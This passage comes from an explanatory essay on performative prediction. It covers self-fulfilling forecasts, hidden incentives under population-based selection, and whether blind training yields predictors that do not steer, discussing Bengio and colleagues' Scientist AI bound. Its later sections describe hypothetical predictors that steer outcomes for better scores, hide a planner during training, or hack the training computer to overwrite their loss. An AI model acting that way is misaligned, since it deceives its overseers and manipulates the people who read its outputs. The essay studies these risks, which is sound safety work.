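| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Survival after the model's introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. In this example, discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the harm has widened the gap between the groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of plausible treatment effects and found harmful models whose discrimination rose by more than 0.1.

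A calibration check would reveal a change at first, because the model forecasts 40% survival for patients who now have a 20% chance. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the forecast falls to 20%, the patients still go untreated, and the forecast is correct. This is the only consistent forecast for them under the hospital's rule, so a program that chose the safest fixed point would have to choose it. The remedy is to forecast survival both with and without radiotherapy.

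van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom it didn't affect. Useful models can therefore look worse after their introduction. A model that directs effective care to high-risk patients brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, which lowers its discrimination, and a hospital that watched only that number might withdraw it.

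A self-fulfilling forecast can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body) to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen, and nobody would find out whether later improvements in the machine could have saved them.

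### What an outside program changes

The choice of which forecast to publish still affects the world when it is made outside the predictor. The chance of a bank run is 80 percentage points lower after a forecast of 10% than after one of 90%, whichever code chose the number. But people can read a written criterion, test it on old cases and object to it before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a preference buried in a network's weights. This seems a good enough reason to move the choice out of the predictor.

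The criterion still depends on the predictor's answers. Suppose the predictor overestimated the chance of a run by six points after every possible forecast, with its estimates capped at 100%. Its estimated map would then have no lower fixed points, leaving 100% as the only consistent answer. A program that publishes the safest consistent answer would publish 100%, and the real chance of a run would be 94.6%. An auditor who read only the criterion would find nothing wrong. The limit on harm relative to silence should catch this case, which is a reason to have both rules.

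Someone also has to define harm. A rule to minimise bank runs, for example, would favour reassuring forecasts even for an insolvent bank, whose depositors might be better off withdrawing their money early. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people and call it a very difficult normative question.

Checking each answer separately is not enough. In the random walk, a single forecast of 75% moves the counter by at most one step, but a long series of them can move it to a chosen target. Bengio and colleagues warn that individually acceptable releases could add up to a much larger effect, so developers also need to limit the total. They also accept that a system built around the predictor may be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

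Finally, the outside program needs evidence about whether its criterion works. For hospital models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and researchers compare patients' outcomes. A hospital can use the results to change its treatment rule while keeping the predictor's training blind. But if it uses them to choose between two predictors, it has begun selecting predictors for their consequences.

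## How consequences get back into the training signal

A stop-gradient limits what a single update can respond to, but developers also decide which version of a predictor to release, what data to collect and when to retrain. Any of these decisions can depend on what happened after earlier forecasts came out.

Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to seek influence even though nobody runs a gradient through its effect on outcomes:

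- The predictor may search internally for the answer with the best expected score.
- Some selection process other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, may favour influential predictors.
- A predictor trained only on historical records may behave differently once its answers can affect events.
- Developers may build a powerful model without gradients, for instance by altering models at random and keeping the best performers, which leaves them no gradient to stop.

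Internal search and changed behaviour after release could both occur even if the training signal were perfectly blind to consequences, but selection brings consequences into the signal itself.

### An outer loop of selection

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiment on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they built two small tests to see which training methods keep it hidden.

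In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best forecast is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Forecasting zero for both then gives an average squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average squared error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first, so its total error is lower even though its forecast of the second number is worse.

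The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. The training method is supposed to count only the current reward, so the agent should defect. If it learns to cooperate, the effects of the agent's actions on later rounds have influenced its training.

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed the tests, although they were scored in the same way as before and each learner's own updates still gave no weight to future results. Population-based training compared learners on results that their earlier behaviour had shaped, and copied the ones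 that had benefited.

Agents still cooperated when the outer loop replaced them after every round, too soon for them to benefit from a later reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be in a better position when the outer loop compares agents. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action, and a similar correlation distorted those estimates even without an outer loop. Q-learning agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

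They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Networks learned to predict clicks, and in some trials an outer loop copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. In these trials the networks reached high accuracy sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

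Among networks of equal accuracy, the outer loop was associated with larger changes when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues built the influence into the simulation, so their results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on a real platform. Farquhar and colleagues later found a similar effect of selection in their own simulated recommender.

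As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the small tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, except that agents in populations of ten with replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping made little difference in the recommender, where the copies grew less alike and so needed different predictions. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another. A newspaper group could rotate several AIs among banks in different towns, but a panic in one town might spread to the next.

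*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post by one of the researchers, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models but gives no results. The test evaluates learning methods, so a tester would first have to give the goal to a model that is already trained. A model that cooperated after reading the goal in a prompt might only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. Fine-tuning the model on immediate rewards and seeing whether it still cooperates would be more straightforward, according to the post.

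### Keeping the version with the better record

Developers can create an outer loop without population-based training. Suppose a published forecast of a petrol shortage makes drivers fill their tanks early, and that a forecast of either 10% or 40% would be self-fulfilling. Developers use blind training on two versions of a predictor in two similar regions, and one version settles at 10% and the other at 40%.

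| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 10% | 40% |
| True probability after publication | 10% | 40% |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Each version is as accurate as it could be about its own region. If the developers compare 30 independent forecasts from each version and keep the one with the lower average penalty, they will choose A more than 99% of the time. Training did not reward either version for making shortages easier to predict, but the developers' choice does. Here the choice happens to reduce shortages, but as with the newspaper's AI, it could equally have favoured a version that made them almost certain.

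The effects of predictions can also get back into the training signal when developers use live results to choose settings, such as how often to retrain or how prominently to display a forecast. Customers can also select for predictable outcomes, even if every company trained its predictor blindly, when they subscribe to the forecaster with the best record and the others go out of business.

To stop consequences from getting back into the training signal inside a company, Bengio and colleagues would choose checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed dataset. Developers would then lose useful information, because a predictor can do well on old records and badly in use.

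### Retraining on what happened after release

Lenders retrain their models on the outcomes of past loans. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a bank may charge a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the extra cost may then cause the default. That default will enter the next training set as evidence that the applicant was risky. Forecasts can also change the information later models receive. In another of their examples, a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra follow-up care exaggerates his symptoms at discharge.

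In policing, forecasts can affect which crimes are recorded by changing where officers patrol. Suppose crime is equally common in two districts, but 60% of patrols go to the first, and police record only the crimes that patrols see. The first district then supplies 60% of the records, and a model retrained on them again assigns 60% of patrols there. The imbalance lasts indefinitely even though the forecasts have no effect on crime.

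A small amount of independent evidence would correct this. If a fifth of the records came from victims' reports, the first district's share would fall to 58%, then 56.4%, and eventually 50%. Hardt calls such a component, which doesn't depend on the model, a stable signal, and proves that retraining can recover it even when the model's own influence is much stronger. (For very strong influence, the proof requires a penalty on large predictions or a rescaling after each round.)

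Retraining with the outcomes held fixed can teach a model the wrong reasons for defaults or patrols, even though it doesn't reward the model for causing them.

### Grades from people who saw the forecast

Sometimes a forecast affects the people who produce the answer used to grade it. For example, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites evidence that price estimates from the property website Zillow directly affect what homes sell for.

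Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 if nobody saw an estimate, and the website's estimate is $450,000. If the estimate moves the sale price a fifth of the way towards itself, the house sells for $410,000 and the recorded error is $40,000, although the estimate was $50,000 too high. If buyers trusted the website more and the price moved halfway, the recorded error would be $25,000. A company that chose between two versions of its estimator by recorded error could therefore keep the one that influences prices more, even if it were no more accurate.

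Medical records can also contain the effects of earlier judgments. Krueger and colleagues cite a case in which asthma patients with pneumonia had a lower predicted risk than other pneumonia patients because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital treated them less aggressively because of that prediction, it would remove the care that had made the prediction accurate.

### Which questions get an answer

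A forecast can also determine whether anyone finds out if it was right. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go badly wrong as a result.

In their example, every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to one group, and one in ten to another. The lender's model has a single adjustable number θ, which can't be negative, and gives these chances of repayment:

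larger group: 1/(1 + e^θ)

smaller group: 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0, both groups get 50%. As θ rises, the smaller group's chance rises and the larger group's falls. With complete records, θ = 0 is best because raising θ would make the forecasts worse for nine applicants in ten.

The lender approves anyone with a forecast of at least 50%. If θ starts even slightly above zero, only the smaller group gets loans. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its upper limit. If that limit is 3, the model gives the smaller group a 95% chance of repaying and the larger group 5%. The larger group gets no loans, so the training data never include the outcomes that would reveal the mistake. The forecasts don't affect whether anyone would repay, so the whole error comes from these missing outcomes.

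Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data. The lender assumes a range for each one's chance of repaying and trains the model against a near-worst case within that range. They prove that this keeps each retraining step within a bounded distance of the one that complete repayment records would give. In a simulated lending problem, the method performed almost as well as retraining on complete records. The bound loosens as the assumed range widens, and a lender that knows nothing about rejected applicants has to assume a range of 0 to 100%.

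Missing answers can also reward a model for driving people away. Suppose a recommender serves two equally large groups with error rates of 10% and 30%, so its average error is 20%. If its choices drive the second group off the platform, the average falls to 10%, although its predictions haven't improved for anyone. Developers can avoid rewarding this by fixing the list of test questions before release and counting every question on it, but they still need a way to learn the answers for people who have left.

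### A model's text in later training data

Language models now learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. Suppose half of each model's training text comes from the previous model, and each model reproduces the patterns in its training text. A quirk in the first model's forecasts then loses half its strength with each generation, leaving about 3% after five generations. If all the text came from the previous model, the quirk would never fade. Hardt analyses such mixtures of real and generated text and works out when the first model's influence disappears.

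That calculation assumes that people copy all generated text equally often. Suppose one forecast in ten is alarming, and people repost each alarming forecast ten times and each calm one once. Alarming forecasts then make up 53% of the copies. A model that imitates those copies will write alarming forecasts at the same rate, and after another round of reposting they will make up 92% of the copies. This selects forecasts for their effect on readers, even though no developer has compared any models. Removing duplicates before training would prevent most of this selection.

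Bengio and colleagues' dataset would record a published forecast as a statement by a named source on a given date. The next predictor could then treat the forecast as evidence of what the previous predictor published, not as an independent report about a bank. This works only if the source is known, and people who repost a forecast often leave it out.

The effects of a language model's outputs can influence its behaviour even without retraining. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's outputs can change the world, which changes the model's later inputs. This loop can lead the model to pursue an objective more effectively while causing harmful side effects. Freezing a model's parameters therefore doesn't remove every feedback loop, though this one affects the model's behaviour in use and not developers' choice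 of which model to keep.

### Whether a sequence of blind runs is blind

Bengio and colleagues allow the dataset for a later training run to include observations made after a predictor's release. So even if each run is blind to the effects of its own predictor, the tenth predictor will depend on the effects of the first nine.

When developers train a predictor on new observations, it doesn't matter whose forecasts those observations describe. If forecasts of 40% led to shortages 40% of the time, a new predictor can learn this equally well from a rival's forecasts or its predecessor's. But when developers select predictors by track record, they have to know which predictor made each forecast, because they are giving that predictor credit for the result.

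By this test, the retraining that moved the crowdfunding forecast from 80% to 60% was learning. But many software teams return to the previous version when a new release performs worse, and this safeguard would have turned the process into selection. The first round of retraining raised the expected penalty from 0.232 to 0.235, so a team that followed the rule and had enough data to detect the change would have restored the 80% forecast and kept it. The team would have ended up with the performative optimum even though every training run was blind.

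A series of training runs can avoid rewarding influence and still settle on a bad outcome. Once retraining has led the newspaper's AI to forecast a bank run with 90% probability, each new dataset confirms that forecast. Banks keep failing even though no training step rewards their failure.

Consequence-invariance doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to events that are still in the future when a run begins. In the random walk, it allowed a predictor to hold the counter near where it stood when the predictor was released. If the counter later reaches +3 by chance and the developers then train a new predictor, that predictor may keep the counter near +3, which the condition would have ruled out for its predecessor.

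Bengio and colleagues' bound on the chance of producing a dangerous predictor also covers one training run at a time, and the surrounding argument assumes that nobody has constructed the data to bring about a particular effect. In later runs, earlier predictors have helped produce the data. If each run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor when all the earlier ones were safe, then the chance that ten runs produce one is at most ten in a million. But the assumption about the data becomes harder to check with every release, and a dangerous predictor that was released could influence the data used to train its successors.

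It therefore seems reasonable to call a sequence blind if developers set the retraining schedule and the acceptance tests for new versions in advance, don't let live results change either, and record every released forecast as an intervention. The Q-learning agents failed even without an outer loop because they had no record of their own previous action. With that record, they could have compared cooperating and defecting after the same past action, and defecting would always have scored 0.5 higher.

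### Measuring a forecast's effect

To judge how serious a leak is, developers need to know how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. The most reliable way to measure this is to vary the forecasts at random. The crowdfunding website could hide a random selection of forecasts, or randomly publish some five points too high and others five points too low. With an influence of 0.4, the success rates of the two published groups would differ by four points. The website would need about 1,200 campaigns in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. A large website could run such a test within months, but bank runs are far too rare for a newspaper to do the same.

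Without randomisation, developers have to rely on past forecasts. Suppose the website has always published 60% for a certain type of campaign, and 60% of those campaigns have succeeded. Its records can't show what would have happened if it had published 80%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove the general result that if a forecast is a fixed function of the information about each case, records can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of that information without further assumptions.

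They identify several conditions that make the separation possible. One is randomness in the published forecasts, which some systems already add for privacy or fairness. Another is rounding. If the website rounds to the nearest ten points, campaigns it rates at 64.9% and 65.1% have almost the same prospects, but their pages show 60% and 70%. If the second group's success rate were four points higher, that would indicate an influence of 0.4, or four points of success for ten points of forecast. A third is an overparameterised forecasting model, whose forecasts depend on the information in a more complicated way than the outcomes do. Developers can then train a second model that takes both the information and the published forecast as inputs.

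All of this requires developers to have saved the forecasts they published, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that standard data collection should change to include these forecasts. Their analysis also assumes that a forecast affects only the case it is about and doesn't change the information used to make it. Bank runs can break the first assumption because panic spreads between banks, and patients who exaggerate their symptoms break the second.

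Hardt's method of estimating influence from two rounds of retraining needs fewer records, but it works only if nothing else changes between rounds. In the crowdfunding case, if a weaker economy had lowered the forecast by another two points in the second round, the estimate would have been 0.57 instead of the correct 0.4.

Delaying the use of new data also helps in some cases. A predictor trained only on records from before its first release can't have affected them, although earlier predictors may have. For later versions, waiting a year gives brief reactions time to fade, but it doesn't remove lasting effects, such as the collapse of a bank after a forecast. Developers can also compare versions less often. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, longer gaps between rounds of selection and smaller populations both led to fewer failures.

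These measurements go out of date as a forecaster gains readers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that one can measure a firm's power by how strongly it influences outcomes. A newspaper that measured its AI's effect on depositors when it had a thousand subscribers would need to measure it again at a million.

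## Whether blind training produces a predictor that does not steer

Suppose the newspaper's developers follow every rule for blind training. They train its AI on bank records from before its release, choose checkpoints by measures computed from those records, and ignore how its published forecasts turn out. They could still produce either of two different systems. A plain predictor works out how likely a bank run is and reports that number. A score-seeking predictor estimates the score each possible number would earn and reports the one with the best estimated score.

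The plain predictor and the score-seeking predictor give the same answers on old records. No report can change what depositors did years ago, so under a proper scoring rule the honest report scores best. But once the newspaper prints the forecasts, depositors react to them. A score-seeking predictor that takes this into account will report a 100% chance of a run, because that report has the best expected Brier score on the bank's influence map, and the real chance will be 94.6%. Training never rewarded this predictor for causing a run, but it also never gave the plain predictor a better score, so it could not favor either one.

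That the training signal doesn't reward influence is therefore one claim, and that the trained system doesn't seek influence is another. Getting from the signal to the system takes three premises:

- Training produces a tendency to seek influence only if it rewards that tendency, or rewards something that brings the tendency along.
- Nothing that makes a predictor accurate brings the tendency along.
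- A predictor that answers plainly in training continues to do so once people act on its answers.

### Habits that training doesn't reward

In *Partial Agency* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski gave an early argument for expecting training not to produce habits it doesn't reward. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly wrongly, raising its loss by 0.01, and so make the next question easier, lowering its loss there by 0.20. Its total loss would fall. But in ordinary supervised learning, the update for the wrong answer reflects only the 0.01 increase, so it weakens whatever produced that answer. The update for the easier question strengthens every part of the network that helped to answer it, including parts that did nothing to make it easier. Demski compares these parts to parasites, because they share the gain without being weakened by the first update. Over time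 they tend to crowd out the part that did the manipulating.

Demski adds that this is not a direct argument against learned search. If a single structure in the network plans all its answers, that structure gets the whole gain and has no parasites to compete with. It could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having much longer-term aims. Demski argues that, in general, a selection process that is indifferent to something can still produce agents that care about it.

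In Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published a few weeks later, the makers of a general-purpose predictor argue about this, and no character is entirely right. An intern worries that the machine will choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician answers that training only moves its outputs towards past observations. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by making events happen.

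### How accuracy could bring search along

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the idea that a trained model may itself be an optimizer, searching for outputs that serve some objective, and that this objective may differ from the loss its developers chose. Some kinds of search help a model predict. For example, looking ahead through the possible moves helps it forecast a chess master's next move. The worry is that a network that has learned such a search may also use it to choose its own answers.

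In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list what a language model trained to predict text might be on the inside. It might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimises its loss, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent that seeks power. They warn that developers who know only that they trained a model on a prediction task can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

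They still think prediction is the easiest objective to instil because it is simple. Their proposals assume a myopic model, which wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its later forecasts. But the score-seeking predictor is also myopic, because it gains only from each answer's effect on the question it answers.

Dai described a more extreme possibility in the comments under *Partial Agency*. A network might learn to minimize the number that the training computer stores as its loss, an aim that would lead to good answers on a very wide range of questions. A sufficiently capable system might then find an output that exploits a flaw in the software reading it, take over the computer and overwrite the number. Another participant thought this unlikely, because learned aims should be simple and easy to specify from a network's inputs. Evolution selected animals for spreading their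 DNA, for example, but they evolved to avoid pain, which is much easier to detect. Dai replied that with varied enough data and enough training, a network with a simpler aim would score worse than one aiming at the stored loss.

One objection in the same discussion is that a plain predictor may not stay plain. A system might start out aiming at accurate answers, then learn that accurate answers always match a certain number in the computer's memory. Its aim could then shift from the answers to the number, even during use, without further training.

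### Reasons to expect plain prediction

Gradient descent builds a network through small improvements, so a flawless score-seeking predictor would have to develop from an error-prone one. The error-prone predictor would sometimes mistake an old record for a current question, distort its answer to influence depositors, and lose accuracy. The next update would then weaken its search for answers that improve its score through influence. Successful steering could offset these losses if training rewarded influence, but blind training does not.

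People who worry about learned search answer that a weak searcher can't yet influence anyone, and that by the time it can, it will also be able to detect when it is in training. It would then never steer during training, where steering would lower its score. That could happen, but the same reasoning would support almost any hidden behaviour. A predictor that answered perfectly in training and crashed as soon as it detected real use would score just as well in training, yet nobody expects training to produce one.

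The comparison is a little unfair, because search might improve accuracy and a routine for crashing would not. But if a predictor reports only probabilities, it's hard to see how searching over its own reports would help. The score-seeking predictor has to estimate the event's probability before it can estimate any scores, and on old records its search returns that same probability. The search therefore wastes computation, which creates some pressure in training to remove it. Search could be more useful to a system that writes free text, because it has to choose among many possible wordings.

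In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) rebut six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. In most of these arguments, a hidden part of the system takes over its behaviour for its own ends. Part of their case is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. That point does not apply to a forecaster of bank runs, which does not imitate people, but several of their rebuttals still do.

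One of the arguments they rebut comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, so a predictor may contain a part that directs its attention to make its predictions more accurate. This part might discover that the best way to improve accuracy is to take control of the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part needs a model of what its choices do, and that two models fit everything it has experienced. In Model N, a choice affects only the rest of the calculation. In Model M, it affects a physical computer on Earth, and through that computer everything else. Both models may include the outside world, which the predictor has to forecast, but only Model M connects the choices to it. That connection makes Model M more complicated, and nothing in the part's experience supports it. A learner that favours simple explanations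 should therefore settle on Model N, which gives it no reason to try to influence anything outside the calculation.

This works well for a predictor trained only on old records, where the right answer exists before the calculation starts. It works less well for the Scientist AI, which has to forecast the effects of its own answers. Its developers would deliberately train it on questions about what happens after it releases a given forecast. That training would supply much of Model M, and the network would then only have to connect the forecast named in the question with the answer it is computing.

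John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, raised the possibility that a predictor never makes this connection. It might know that the world contains a machine that makes accurate predictions, but not recognize that machine as itself. Cohen and Hutter also observe that today's planning programs seem to work without any theory of which part of the world they are. But a more capable system might still make the connection, especially if doing so improved its forecasts.

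Cohen and Hutter also consider a hidden planner that answers honestly in training only to protect its parameters until release. They argue that the planner has no evidence for a world that lasts beyond the next update, and that it would have almost nothing to do in training except approve the answers of whatever part makes the predictions. That task is so simple that training should replace the planner with a constant or reuse its parameters for something that improves accuracy.

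The planner might deteriorate even if it shares parameters with the useful part of the network. A network trained to recognise both pictures and music would gradually get worse at music if developers stopped training it on music. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network. They also point out that *Risks from Learned Optimization* claimed only that such deception could happen, and drew its examples from systems trained by reinforcement learning.

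A predictor of human behaviour has to work out people's plans, so it must contain some ability to plan. But Cohen and Hutter argue that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If a network predicts the emails a fraudster would send, it has only described the fraud, and nobody loses money unless someone connects the network's output to an email account.

The honest target could also be a problem. Paul Christiano suggested that some explanations of a predictor's data might involve intelligent beings elsewhere who generate the data and later insert well-timed errors to serve their own ends. A predictor that gave weight to such an explanation would repeat the errors. Cohen and Hutter answer that there is always a simpler explanation, which keeps the process the beings use to choose the data but leaves out the beings. Bengio and colleagues add that a posterior that gave weight to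 a hidden schemer would also predict the harm the schemer would cause, so the outside program would withhold more answers.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

These arguments make a steering predictor seem unlikely without giving a probability. Bengio and colleagues try to put an upper limit on that probability with a theorem. They start with a harmful event H, such as severe harm to many users of a mental-health chatbot. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, except those the outside program withholds as too risky, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. The probabilities in this comparison come from the honest posterior.

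They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that predictors in the same band have almost the same loss. Two quantities then matter:

- **R_shell** describes networks before training, when their parameters are random. In each band, some fraction of these networks is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
- **C_bad** describes what training does within a band. It is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous fraction can become, in any band and at any step of training.

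The theorem states that at every step t,

P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes three lines. The total probability is a weighted average over the bands B:

P_t(dangerous) = sum over B of P_t(dangerous | B) × P_t(B).

Each P_t(dangerous | B) is at most C_bad × P_0(dangerous | B) by the definition of C_bad, where P_0 refers to random networks. This is at most C_bad × R_shell by the definition of R_shell. The weights P_t(B) add up to 1, so the weighted average is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

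For example, suppose there are three bands, in which one, two and four of every billion random networks are dangerous, respectively. R_shell is then four in a billion. If training can multiply the dangerous fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is at most four in a million.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows by algebra once one assumes the limit C_bad. Their formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, which is easy to satisfy. If one random network in a trillion were dangerous in every band, and training always produced a dangerous one, the condition would hold with C_bad equal to a trillion. The bound would then be 1, which any probability satisfies. The theorem is reassuring only if there are separate reasons to think that the product of C_bad and the fraction of random networks that are dangerous is small.

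### Ten thousand errors or one

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which random networks would almost never make. In the board game Go, for example, if one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. This example comes from *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the argument. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it internally represents as true.)

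Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the chatbot. Suppose it can cause severe harm only if the predictor wrongly judges 100 replies to each of 100 users to be safe. That takes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a strange assumption for a neural network, because all its answers come from the same parameters. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned something false, such as that slowly growing emotional dependence is harmless, and therefore misjudges all 10,000 replies. About one predictor in 1,000 would then make every error. Each error could still have a probability of 1%, so researchers who measured error rates one reply at a time would see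 nothing unusual.

In a smaller example, the newspaper's AI overestimated the chance of a run by about six points after every possible forecast, which made 100% the only self-consistent number to print. This required 101 errors, one for each whole percentage from 0% to 100%. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10^−202, but a single misplaced constant in the network could cause them all.

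The Go calculation has a related weakness. A network trained only to predict the moves of strong players wins far more often than one that plays at random, although its training never rewarded winning. The rarity of a skill among random networks is therefore poor evidence that it is rare among networks that predict accurately.

Bengio and colleagues have an answer to this, because R_shell compares only predictors with similar losses. They argue that a false idea broad enough to affect thousands of safety judgments should also conflict with paraphrases, logical implications and other evidence, which would raise the predictor's loss. They also require developers to give questions about harm substantial weight in training. Only the honest posterior reaches the minimum loss.

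How much this helps depends on how heavily the objective penalizes errors in small probabilities. Suppose the posterior gives a reply a 1% chance of causing harm and the predictor outputs 0.01%. Compared with outputting 1%, this adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty, but about 0.036 to the expected logarithmic penalty. An objective based on squared error would barely penalize an underestimate that might let a dangerous reply through.

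An appendix to the paper replaces the assumption of independent errors with a geometric argument. It assumes that every predictor in a band has the same total squared error, spread over d independent directions, m of which matter for the harm, and that all ways of spreading the error are equally likely. Those m directions then receive a share of m/d on average, and a much larger share is extremely rare. With a million directions, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1%, and the appendix's formula gives a chance below 10^−849 that the share is 2% or more.

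Real networks may not spread their errors so evenly. Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate can collapse if a network can change a lot in the harmful directions without much effect on its loss. A shared false idea that the training questions rarely test would be an error of this kind. This seems the weakest point in the sparsity argument, because such ideas are a normal way for a learning system to be wrong.

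The argument for a small C_bad is that blind training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training may still favour some networks over others with the same loss, but it should favour dangerous ones only if danger happens to correlate with something that affects the updates, such as gradient size. This could plausibly happen because gradient descent may find one simple rule much more easily than 10,000 separate exceptions. If the simple rule is wrong about harm, training could make the coordinated errors far more common than they are among random networks with the same loss.

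### Testing the bound

Nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They propose instead to look for evidence that a claimed value of R_shell is too low. Researchers would start from many independent random initialisations, train predictors from them, and group the results by loss. They would then try to find dangerous predictors in each group by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Many dangerous predictors in a narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. (If they turned up only after training, C_bad might be to blame, but that would be equally bad for the bound.)

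Finding no dangerous predictors would show much less. If researchers tested 3,000 independently trained predictors and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 1,000, even if their tests never missed a dangerous predictor. Such an experiment could easily miss the shared false idea. Drawing more random networks wouldn't help much either, because random networks almost never have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy level.

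They also propose a test for C_bad. Researchers could take predictors with similar losses and check whether gradients, or other quantities that affect training, correlate with how dangerous the predictors are. A strong correlation would suggest that C_bad is large.

Readers who don't accept the limit on C_bad can use a simpler result in the paper, which needs neither C_bad nor R_shell. If training converges to the honest posterior, and releasing the posterior's answers through the outside program is safe enough, then releasing the trained predictor's answers becomes safe enough in the limit. But real training stops before that limit, and developers would still have to show that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

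The sparsity argument also doesn't cover harms that need only one or two errors. A single false forecast might start a bank run, and the calculation gives no reason to think a single false forecast would be rare. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from their safety claim.

### Criticisms of the Scientist AI

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a predictor that ignores its own effects will give wrong answers. They thought the predictor would forecast a world where its answers have no effect, or where it doesn't exist. The objection is correct for such predictors, including the counterfactual oracle. It doesn't apply to the 2026 version, which treats a released answer as an intervention and forecasts what follows. But that version needs detailed knowledge of how people react to its answers, which a predictor would also need in order to steer.

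Another criticism of the 2025 version is that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, because the same correlations can fit several causal models. On this view, laboratories that let their AI run experiments will overtake those that don't. A partial answer is that records written by people already contain a lot of causal knowledge, including the results of experiments. In the 2026 version, the outside program can also run searches and use tools, and later training runs can include new observations. This reduces the disadvantage, though a company racing its competitors might still not accept the delay.

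Critics also feared that a model trained on human writing would learn to play human characters, some of them malicious. In the 2025 talk and the 2026 paper, the training data separate established facts from claims somebody made, so that a threat in the data is evidence about its author and not an example to imitate. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he replied that the statements a model uses in its explanations might drift from their ordinary meanings, and that he couldn't completely rule this out.

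One objection to the 2025 version also applies to the 2026 version. Someone might ask how to cure cancer and receive an honest answer that includes building a powerful AI agent. The predictor wouldn't be pursuing a goal, but a person who followed its answer would create a system that did. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on top of the predictor to future work.

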